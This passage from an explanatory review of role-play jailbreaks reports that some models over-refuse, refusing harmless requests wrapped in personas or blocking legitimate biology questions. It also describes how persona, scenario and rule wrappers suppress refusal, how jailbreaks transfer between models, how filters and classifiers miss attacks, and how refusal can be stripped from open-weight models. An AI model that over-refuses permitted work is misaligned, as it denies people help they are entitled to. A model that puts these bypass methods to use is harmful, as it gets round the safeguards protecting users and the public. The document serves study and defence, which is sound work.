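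Most of the drop at the start of the reply came from the difference getting shorter. On AdvBench, the difference was 17% to 29% of its unwrapped length at the start of the reply, compared with 88% to 99% at the request. Its direction also changed, but less consistently across the groups.

Some of the contrast between the two places arises because these models process text from left to right. Wrapper text that comes after the request cannot change the internal states at the request, only those at later tokens, including the ones just before the reply. A high score at the request is therefore partly guaranteed.

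The comparison between lost and kept refusals avoids this problem because both scores come from the same place. The gap between the two groups' scores persisted when the researchers used one shared reference for both groups and left out wrappers with few kept refusals. The gap is still a correlation, since the requests that the model still refused may have been more blatant, or different in some other way that affected both the score and the reply.

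The score also describes average differences between groups of requests. When it is low, the model could still represent a request as harmful along another direction.

Chowdhury and colleagues also found the pattern in a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. The security-exercise wrapper raised its harmful compliance from 2.5% to 34.2%. For newly answered requests, the scores were 0.74 at the request and 0.07 at the start of the reply. They also found the pattern with role-play prompts that other language models had written. Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made little difference, and harmful compliance was still 91.1% on AdvBench and 87.9% on HarmBench.

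### Persona, scenario and rules

To test the wrapper's parts, Chowdhury and colleagues divided each wrapper into three pieces. The persona text specifies who should answer, the scenario text presents the request as part of a situation, and the rules, which come last, set the task and the form of the reply. They tried all eight combinations of these pieces on 457 pairs of requests, keeping the request and the remaining text unchanged.

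The rates below are averages over Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5, both test sets and all four wrappers:

| Parts present | Harmful compliance | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Rules | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and rules | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and rules | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

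No part had a large effect alone. The scenario raised harmful compliance by 5.4 points and the rules raised it by 12.5. Together they raised it by 52 points, compared with the roughly 18 points predicted by adding the two effects.

With Qwen3 included, adding the scenario to the rules raised harmful compliance by 38.4 points, and adding the rules to the scenario raised it by 53.7. Adding the persona to both raised it by another 12.4. The persona looks less important here partly because the scenario and rules had already removed most refusals. In the three-model results, the persona added 31.2 points to the scenario alone and 24.5 to the rules alone.

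Averaging each part's contribution over the six possible orders of adding them gives a fairer comparison. By the figures in the table, the rules account for about 27 points of the total rise, the scenario for 24 and the persona for 15. The persona still contributes least in these professional wrappers, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 12.4 and 53.7.

The judging adds more uncertainty, because the model that labelled the replies marked 9,302 of 58,496 as uncertain, and some others fit neither refusal nor harmful compliance. If all of these judgments were wrong in the least favourable way, the persona's effect of 12.4 points could be anything from −26.5 to +46.3, while the scenario's effect would stay above 9.9 points and the rules' effect above 17.9. Such coordinated errors are unlikely, but the persona result is clearly less secure than the other two.

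Prompts with similar refusal rates could also produce different amounts of harmful help. Models refused about 24% of prompts whether they combined a persona with a scenario or a scenario with rules, but harmful compliance was 50.5% for the first combination and 65.8% for the second. Rules that demand a specific form of answer may make it harder for a model to reply with generalities, though the study didn't test that explanation.

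### Restoring the refusal

To test for causation, Chowdhury and colleagues edited the internal states at the tokens just before the reply and left the prompt unchanged. Their repair adds *r* − δ to the states for wrapped harmful requests. In the two-number example, *r* − δ is (3, 4) − (2, −1) = (1, 5). Adding (1, 5) to those states changes the wrapped difference from (2, −1) back to (3, 4), the difference without a wrapper.

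With the best settings, the repair restored every lost refusal in Llama-3.1, under all four wrappers and on both test sets. In the opposite test, removing the matching signal from plain requests eliminated up to 96.8% of refusals. The states just before the reply can therefore control whether a model refuses.

Results varied elsewhere. On AdvBench, the best repair restored 71.1% of Qwen2.5's lost refusals under the threat-analyst wrapper. In Qwen3, it raised refusals by 99.2 points under the security-exercise wrapper but by only 0.2 under the military one. All these figures are optimistic because the researchers built and tested the repairs on the same requests and reported the strongest settings.

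A stricter experiment measured the average shift each part of the wrapper caused in the model's internal states, then reversed that shift for 258 other requests. Without the persona text, reversing the scenario's shift cut harmful compliance by 13.2 to 71.7 points, depending on the model, and reversing the rules' shift cut it by 10.9 to 35.0 points. With the persona text present, several of the effects nearly disappeared. However, 230 of the 258 requests had already appeared in earlier analyses of Llama.

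Some of these edits made models refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. Reversing the scenario's shift raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. Such edits show that the states influence refusal, but they don't restore the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

The replies to harmless requests were already poor before any edit. In Llama, with the scenario and rules from the security-exercise wrapper, only 14.3% of replies to harmless requests gave useful help, and 57.4% were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. The judge also labelled 31.4% of all replies to harmless requests as harmful compliance. The wrapper may have led the model to write unrequested attack material, or the judge may have mistaken defensive advice for an attack. Chowdhury and colleagues cannot tell which, and nobody has checked a representative sample of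 these labels by hand. Either problem could also account for some of the harmful compliance on harmful requests.

The team also looked for the components responsible in Llama-3.1-8B. Attention heads are parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers replaced the outputs of three heads in one layer with outputs recorded without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points, while refusals of harmless requests rose by only 0.4. Replacing the outputs of random groups of other heads had no comparable effect.

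It remains unclear what the three heads do. The researchers thought the heads might distinguish instructions to carry out an activity from instructions to analyse it. Swapping outputs between such prompts had a large effect, but so did some swaps between two differently worded instructions to analyse. The researchers also tested whether one component that responds to the rules acts through a particular group of heads, and found no sign that it does. Although they identified influential components, they did not find how the wrapper's words lead to the lost refusal.

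The repairs also don't prove that wrappers work by weakening the signal just before the reply. An edit could restore a refusal through a mechanism the wrapper never affected, much as braking can stop a car with a stuck accelerator.

### Correcting refusal and persona together

Bosco and Srinivasan found in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (September 2026) that strengthening refusal alone was not enough against role-play. Their main model was Falcon-Mamba-7B, a state-space model that carries forward a running summary of the text instead of using attention to look back at earlier tokens. When a detector flagged a prompt as harmful, they strengthened the refusal direction while the model wrote its reply.

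They measured attack success as the share of replies that another model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified as unsafe. Strengthening refusal reduced that share from 98.0% to 5.0% for prompts that fixed the opening of the reply, and from 87.0% to 16.5% for fictional framing. For a DAN-style persona prompt, it fell only from 81.5% to 30.0%.

The replies to the persona prompt suggest why. Strengthening the refusal direction raised the number that opened with a disclaimer from 13 to 169 out of 200, but some of those replies then went on to give the requested answer. The researchers think the persona in the prompt kept steering the model back toward that answer as it wrote. Qi and colleagues found that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and in this experiment a refusal limited to those tokens could fail.

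The second correction suppresses what Bosco and Srinivasan call the persona direction, the average change that the wrapper makes to the internal states for harmful requests. They tested the corrections separately and together, on Falcon-Mamba with the DAN-style prompt and on Mistral-7B with a stronger prompt resembling AIM:

| Correction | Falcon-Mamba-7B, DAN-style | Mistral-7B, AIM-style |
|---|---|---|
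| None | 81.5% | 97.0% |
| Strengthen refusal | 38.0% | 77.0% |
| Suppress persona | 79.5% | 96.0% |
| Both | 17.5% | 5.0% |

The 38.0% differs from the earlier 30.0% because this comparison edited a single layer. Suppressing the persona did almost nothing alone but made the refusal correction much more effective. But the benefit varied, and on Mistral with ordinary role-play, both corrections together reduced attack success only from 86.0% to 51.0%. The 5.0% result comes from a single run, and the researchers couldn't test it again on Llama-3.1-8B because the AIM-style prompt worked on that model only 1.0% of the time. They say the combined correction is specific to this kind of attack.

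It also mattered where the researchers measured the two directions. Each layer adds its output to a running total that it passes to the next layer. In Mistral's running total, the persona and refusal directions were closely aligned, with a cosine of about 0.75, so suppressing one also cancelled the other, and attack success for the AIM-style prompt stayed at 100%. In the output of an attention step, before it joined the running total, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so the researchers could change each separately.

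"Persona" means something different in this study than in Chowdhury and colleagues' study, so the larger role it seems to play here does not necessarily contradict their findings. Chowdhury and colleagues added or removed the text that says who should answer. The persona direction captures the average effect of a whole wrapper, including any scenario and rules. It also comes from a particular wrapper, whereas the Assistant Axis comes from hundreds of roles.

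The studies also count success differently. In Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, one correction often restored every refusal, but for three of their models they counted refusals with the phrase-matching program. That program could count a reply as a refusal if it opened with a disclaimer and then gave only a little procedural help. Bosco and Srinivasan used Llama-Guard to classify the whole reply, and two human raters agreed with its classifications 94.8% of the time. Checking the repaired replies with the same kind of classifier would show how much of the disagreement between the studies is real.

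### Shared representations across jailbreaks

The refusal direction appears to be similar even in models with very different designs. Bosco and Srinivasan found a rotation that aligned Llama's internal states with Falcon-Mamba's, and used it to map Llama's refusal direction onto Falcon-Mamba. Removing the mapped direction from Falcon-Mamba raised attack success on plain harmful requests from 10.5% to 44.0%, about as much as removing its own refusal direction (41.5%). When they removed a random direction, the success rate was 9.0%.

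Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, studied whether such similarities help explain why one jailbreak works on several models. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests and collected ten replies to each prompt from 20 open models. The StrongREJECT judge scored the replies.

They measured similarity between models using 10,000 harmless prompts, so that refusals would not affect the result. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts whose internal states were closest to its own in each model, then divided the number of neighbours the two models shared by the number that appeared in either list. If the models shared 50 of the 100 neighbours for each prompt, the similarity would be 50/150, or about 0.33.

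The more similar two models were, the better a jailbreak's average score on one predicted whether it would succeed on the other. The scores were never poor predictors for highly similar models, and they also worked well for some dissimilar pairs. The link between similarity and prediction was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

Similar models might also share training data or safety methods, which could explain the correlation. To test whether similarity itself helps jailbreaks transfer, Angell and colleagues trained one model to imitate another's answers to harmless requests. The two models' internal states became more alike, and jailbreaks transferred between them more often, even though the training included none of the other model's replies to harmful requests.

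Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, as well as gaps in safety training. This would help explain why persona prompts written for ChatGPT in 2023 also worked on PaLM 2 and Vicuna. But their results combine role-play with ciphers, translations and other methods, so they don't show that persona prompts transfer between models for the same reason as the other methods.

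## Defences against role-play prompts, and what they cost

In spring 2023, Claude v1.3 refused harmful requests placed in the AIM persona prompt, but it also refused a harmless question in the same prompt. It had apparently learned to react to the role-play more than to the harm. Other kinds of attack still worked, and Wei and colleagues concluded that training against one type of attack is not enough.

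A chatbot can refuse AIM outright with little harm to users, since few people have an honest use for it. But ordinary requests also involve characters and invented scenes. A novelist may want a con man who brags about his trade, and a language teacher may want the chatbot to play a rude customer. A model that treats characters and invented scenes as warning signs will refuse some of these requests, which is called over-refusal.

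With phishing, over-refusal mostly affects people who are open about what they are doing, because a fraudster can ask for a payroll reminder without mentioning phishing and get one. A bank's training department may ask for a fake phishing email to test its staff, and a charity may want an annotated example to show older people what to look for. Both requests name phishing, so a cautious model may refuse them, as ChatGPT refused Heiding and colleagues in 2023.

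A message to a commercial chatbot may have to get past several defences. Suppose three defences each stop 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly stop 1% of harmless messages. If their mistakes are independent, 0.1% of jailbreaks (0.1³) get through and about 3% of harmless messages (1 − 0.99³) are wrongly stopped. In practice the mistakes are related. A request for a payroll reminder looks harmless to all three defences for the same reason, so a fourth of the same kind would probably let it through too.

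### Filters on the incoming message

An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the chatbot and either blocks it or passes it on. It can look for the harmful request or for the role-play text around it. Popular role-play text is easier to detect than the request, because many people paste in the same text and change only the request.

Piet and colleagues tested how long such a filter stays useful. Their dataset, JailbreaksOverTime, has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless messages from February to December 2023. The harmless messages come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection and from JailbreakChat. The researchers sampled the JailbreakChat prompts for each day in proportion to their votes.

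A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. The researchers then retrained a detector every week without new human labels. The detector labelled the latest messages itself, and they added those labels to its training data as if they were correct. This reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%, with false alarms on 0.1% of harmless messages. Retraining on the detector's own labels worked as well as having people label every message.

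Piet and colleagues found that general-purpose jailbreaks changed slowly enough for a detector to learn from its own guesses as if they were facts. A new version of DAN usually kept much of the old one, so the detector could recognize it by the familiar parts and then learn the new ones. A company can also update a small filter far more often than it can retrain a large chatbot, whose safety training may be months behind the latest jailbreaks.

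Self-training would fail against a completely new kind of wrapper, because the detector would label it harmless and learn from the mistake. A second system, active monitoring, is meant for these cases and tests what a wrapper does. It separates the wrapper from the request, combines the wrapper with other questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a model answers them. If the model does, the wrapper is a jailbreak. In the film club, this would mean trying the story of the usher and his grandson with several other films to see whether it draws out those endings too.

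When Piet and colleagues allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless messages, active monitoring missed 4.1% of jailbreaks and the weekly retrained detector missed 0.2%. PromptGuard, an existing detector, missed 13.1%. But active monitoring caught some machine-generated attacks that the retrained detector had missed. The researchers suggest using active monitoring to alert human analysts to new threats, since its false alarms could spoil automatic retraining.

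False alarms matter a lot when attacks are rare, as with Saha Roy and colleagues' phishing detector. If one message in 1,000 is a jailbreak and a jailbreak detector catches nearly all of them, about half of its warnings are correct at a false alarm rate of 0.1%. At a rate of 1%, only one in eleven is correct.

These results come from conditions that favoured the filter. Every jailbreak was a single message written by a person for general use, and the study assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector. In a longer conversation there may be no wrapper to recognize. *Guarding the Guardrails* points out that a user can steer a chatbot through a series of harmless-looking messages whose purpose becomes clear only late in the conversation. Many filters sort messages by type of harm, such as violence or hate, and those labels reveal little about the earlier messages.

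A filter can also fail because it is less capable than the chatbot it protects. Wei and colleagues give the example of a filter that cannot flag a harmful request written in Base64 because it cannot read Base64. They argue that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model. Persona prompts are usually in ordinary language, so even a small filter can process the words, but it may not identify the request hidden in a complicated story.

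### System instructions over user instructions

The next defence is to rank the system message above the user's message. If the model follows this ranking, a user's persona prompt can't override the developer's rules, however convincing its story is.

An experiment by Wei and colleagues shows how much an instruction's position can matter. They tried the Evil Confidant persona prompt as a user message and as a system message on the same 32 requests:

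| Model (2023) | In the user message | In the system message |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 88% |

GPT-4 never gave a harmful answer when the persona came from the user, but gave one about half the time when the persona came from the position reserved for the developer. Ranking the developer's instructions above the user's therefore protects an honest developer from users, but doesn't stop a dishonest developer from misusing the model.

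Newer models follow the ranking much more reliably in their makers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on the company's flagship model of September 2026, reports that the model had a 99.99% success rate in resisting users' attempts to override system or developer instructions. OpenAI considers the test saturated, meaning it has almost no room left to measure improvement. The attacks came from GPT-Red, an automated attacker that OpenAI also uses in training.

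A model can score almost perfectly on this test and still be vulnerable to role-play, because the ranking only settles conflicts between instructions, and a role-play prompt may not create one. If the film club's system message forbids revealing an ending, the usher's story conflicts with it, and the system message should take priority. If the message only tells the model to be friendly and talk about films, there is no conflict, and the model has to rely on its safety training, as it does for most harmful requests that a developer hasn't thought to forbid.

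### Safety training on role-play

In 2023, safety training on plain requests did not carry over well to role-play. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4 answered disallowed requests 82% less often than GPT-3.5, yet the role-play prompt AIM still worked on three quarters of Wei and colleagues' curated requests.

The obvious remedy is to add role-play attacks to the training data, but this can go wrong, as it did with Claude v1.3. If every training example with a persona prompt ends in a refusal, the model can score perfectly by refusing all personas. The training data would also need to include the same personas with harmless requests, so that the right reply depends only on the request.

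OpenAI now uses other models to write many of its attacks. The test below used a fixed set of prompts by attacker models that OpenAI had instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models. It shows the share of attacks each model refused, without the filters and classifiers that normally surround it. These are OpenAI's own figures, from September 2026:

| Subject of the attack | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
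|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyber | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

The comparison that appears to show an enormous improvement since GPT-5.6 Sol favours the newer models. The attackers had aimed the prompts at older models, so low scores for GPT-5.6 Sol would be expected, as OpenAI acknowledges. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, objects that Astra "gets to 'move last'". OpenAI partly addressed this by taking half of the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. Astra's high scores therefore probably reflect more than memory of particular attacks, but they don't show how it would do against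 prompts written to beat it.

The results are also sorted by subject rather than technique, so readers can't tell how many of the attacks used role-play or how well those attacks worked. None of the five categories is fraud.

A harder test let the attacker read each reply and change its approach over several turns. Astra passed only if it avoided unsafe help in all of a given number of attempts. It did better than earlier models, but its worst-case score was still far from 100%, according to the LessWrong commentary, which argues that a determined person will be able to jailbreak the model. Astra also failed to refuse 8.5% of the fixed cyber prompts, and even a small failure rate helps someone who keeps trying.

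OpenAI warns that some of the higher scores for Luna, its smallest GPT-6 model, may come from a broad tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. More than three years after Claude v1.3, a good jailbreak score can still partly reflect over-refusal.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra acts more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol when carrying out tasks for a user who wants help committing fraud. This differs from a chat about the wording of an email, because a model working as an agent might send messages or fill in forms. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5, from June 2026, performed about as well as the company's previous models on prompts that test its usage policy.

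### Rewarding safe answers

OpenAI's safe-completion training, in use since GPT-5, changes what the model learns from such examples, because it rewards the helpfulness and safety of the reply (*h* × *s*). With invented scores, it might grade four replies like this:

| Request | Reply | *h* | *s* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam email, asked for through a persona | Finished scam email | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
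| Same | Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Same | Explanation of how such scams work and how to spot them | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| Payroll reminder, no purpose given | Finished email | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

Role-play changes how a request looks, but if the defence scores the model's output, a scam email still gets a low score whichever character is supposed to be speaking. The model can also help safely with part of a request instead of refusing, which should reduce over-refusal. For example, a charity that wants to warn older people about scams would get most of what it needs.

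The scheme still depends on a person or model scoring safety correctly. Bin Safi's comparison of automated judges showed that graders can mistake harmful text for harmless fiction, and a model trained on such scores would learn to make the same mistake. Better scoring would not help with the case in the last row, because the email itself is harmless.

OpenAI reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 models and refuses fewer harmless ones. The company tested both on conversations that earlier models had found difficult, so the results don't estimate how often either mistake happens in normal use. Despite the overall improvement, over-refusal rose slightly in the most heavily guarded subjects. On harmless biology questions, the share answered without over-refusing fell from 98.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 97.8% for Astra, while the share of safe replies to severe requests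 rose from 94.3% to 99.8%.

### Reasoning about policy before answering

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they reply, and developers can train them to apply a safety policy in that reasoning. The model can then consider what the user would end up with. For the film club, it might note that the usher's speech would tell a real person how the film ends. A wrapper changes who is speaking and why, but it doesn't change that conclusion.

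In principle, having a model reason about the outcome before it answers should also reduce over-refusal, because a harmless question inside the AIM prompt leads to a harmless answer. Claude v1.3, which answered without this reasoning, refused such a question.

The evidence that reasoning helps models resist jailbreaks is mixed. In Chowdhury and colleagues' tests, Qwen3 gave harmful help while playing a role about as often with reasoning as without it. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude models did less well than OpenAI's own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In one scenario, Claude resisted better with reasoning switched off. In another, the gap between Claude and o3 disappeared once the researchers allowed for errors by the automatic grader.

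A model can use its reasoning to apply a policy, but also to work out how to satisfy the user. Which it does presumably depends on its training. Qwen3 may not have learned to use its reasoning to question a role.

This kind of policy check has to happen in the model's reasoning, which users can also influence. OpenAI measured how often its models followed instructions about how to reason, such as to alternate capital and lowercase letters. With about 1,000 tokens of reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol complied 16.1% of the time and Astra 60.9%. When told not to reason about a question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. OpenAI studied this because it monitors the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The questions were harmless, so the test doesn't show whether such instructions also weaken a model's policy checks.

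### Classifiers on the reply

An output classifier checks the chatbot's answer before the user sees it and can block it. In theory, this is the best point at which to stop a role-play jailbreak, because even if the role-play gets the chatbot to answer, the answer must still contain the harmful material to be of any use.

A classifier that checks only the chatbot's reply can raise false alarms, because chatbots sometimes produce offensive text without being jailbroken. Checking the prompt as well gives the classifier more context. Piet and colleagues describe Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as a hybrid of prompt-based and response-based approaches, but object that the system doesn't account for jailbreaks changing over time.

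For Astra, OpenAI uses two stages. A fast classifier scans every conversation and decides only whether it concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a slower model, trained to reason about safety, classifies the reply against a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. Dividing the work this way reduces cost. If the fast check costs 1 unit per conversation, the slow one costs 100, and the fast one sends 2% of conversations to the slow one, the average cost is 1 + 0.02 × 100 = 3 units, compared with 100 for using the slow check on everything.

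The drawback of this saving is that the slow check never runs on text the fast one lets through. Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect, and their argument applies to the fast check. OpenAI may have reduced the problem by basing some of its fast classifiers on Astra's internal states, which carry information the large model has extracted from the text. In higher-risk uses, a classifier of this type can also pause a reply while the slower model checks it.

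OpenAI tested the whole system. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used an estimated 200,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and the searchers could see Astra's reasoning and the safeguard policies, which an outside attacker cannot. The searchers found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with software attacks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, which included how much a jailbreak reduced the model's abilities. OpenAI still expects any model of this type to have some general-purpose jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find.

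Tighter classifiers stop more harmless work. SecureBio, an outside organisation, tested Astra with its safeguards on biology requests, and OpenAI published the results:

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refused, of the requests it should refuse | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| Allowed, of the harmless requests | 99% | 95.3% |

The system stopped 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. Many people would accept that increase for questions that could help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the launch, warned that extra checks could interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

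### Why these classifiers may miss phishing

The fast classifier in OpenAI's system looks for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fake notice about a suspended bank account appears to be about banking, so the classifier is unlikely to pass the conversation on unless the user mentions phishing or hacking. Even if phishing counts as cybersecurity, OpenAI's examples of restricted help concern finding weaknesses in software and building attacks on them.

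Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 similarly describes additional safeguards for high-risk areas "such as biology and cybersecurity". Both companies have usage policies against fraud and may check for it in other ways. But the strongest classifiers are tested on weapons and hacking, and good results on those tests are little evidence of protection against scam emails.

Extending the same method to phishing would be difficult. Detailed instructions for growing a dangerous virus are recognizable, and few people have an honest need for them, whereas phishing text can match honest business mail word for word. Blocking 4.7% of ordinary business emails would affect office workers everywhere, not just the small group of specialists inconvenienced when the same share of harmless biology questions is blocked. Fraudsters could still write phishing emails themselves.

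A phishing classifier could do better on messages that contain more evidence, such as a well-known company's name next to a web address that doesn't belong to it. It could also catch the cases where role-play matters most, when a user openly asks for a scam and relies on the chatbot's character to write it. It could still miss fraudsters who never mention fraud.

### Watching accounts

Account monitoring tracks a user's activity over time. OpenAI's system for Astra refers accounts for closer review when they pass set levels of biological, chemical or cyber risk. The review is automated at first and sometimes involves a person. OpenAI may then restrict what the account can do, ask the user to apply for a special access programme, or suspend or ban the account. OpenAI has also trained Astra to apply stricter limits to users the company has flagged as high-risk.

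Role-play can disguise a single request, but it is less useful for disguising a pattern of requests, because someone who asks the same question through 20 personas leaves a record of 20 attempts. An account's history may also help detect phishing text requested without a jailbreak. One bank notice is unremarkable, but an account that writes notices from a dozen unrelated banks, each with a deadline and a link, is worth reviewing, although it might belong to an advertising agency.

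Businesses that build products on OpenAI's models can send OpenAI an identifier for each user, which lets it act against one person without cutting off the whole business. But OpenAI's published risk levels for Astra, like its classifiers, cover weapons and hacking. Heiding and Lermen cite OpenAI's work against fraud networks, which shows that it also investigates accounts for scams, but not how many it misses.

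OpenAI calls enforcement by account "a coarse tool" and expects it to catch some people who are defending systems. It therefore lets security researchers and life-science organisations apply for verification programmes that relax some of the restrictions while monitoring continues. Verification helps because a company can check who its customers are, whereas a chatbot cannot tell whether a user really trains bank staff, however carefully it reads the prompt.

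OpenAI says its cyber programme is for understanding code, finding weaknesses and testing repairs. Writing practice phishing emails is a different kind of work, and the charity making a leaflet for older people is unlikely to apply for special access for one example. Verification suits professionals who need a model every day. Whether everyone else gets a refusal or a useful answer still depends mainly on how the model has learned to respond.

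### Models that anyone can download

Most of these defences run on a company's own computers. Input filters, output classifiers and account monitoring are separate from the model, so someone who downloads an open-weight model doesn't have to install them and has no account for the company to suspend. That person also writes the system message, so ranking it above the user's message gives no protection.

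When a user has the weights, the model's own training is the only defence left, and the user can undo that too. Arditi and colleagues did so by suppressing the refusal direction, and the makers of Dolphin did so by further training. Researchers have tested repairs that act on a model's internal states, but these work only if the person running the model wants them.

A company that hosts an open model for others can add filters and monitor accounts. Someone running the model privately has no such provider, and may not need DAN or AIM, because a model without refusals will write the scam email when asked.
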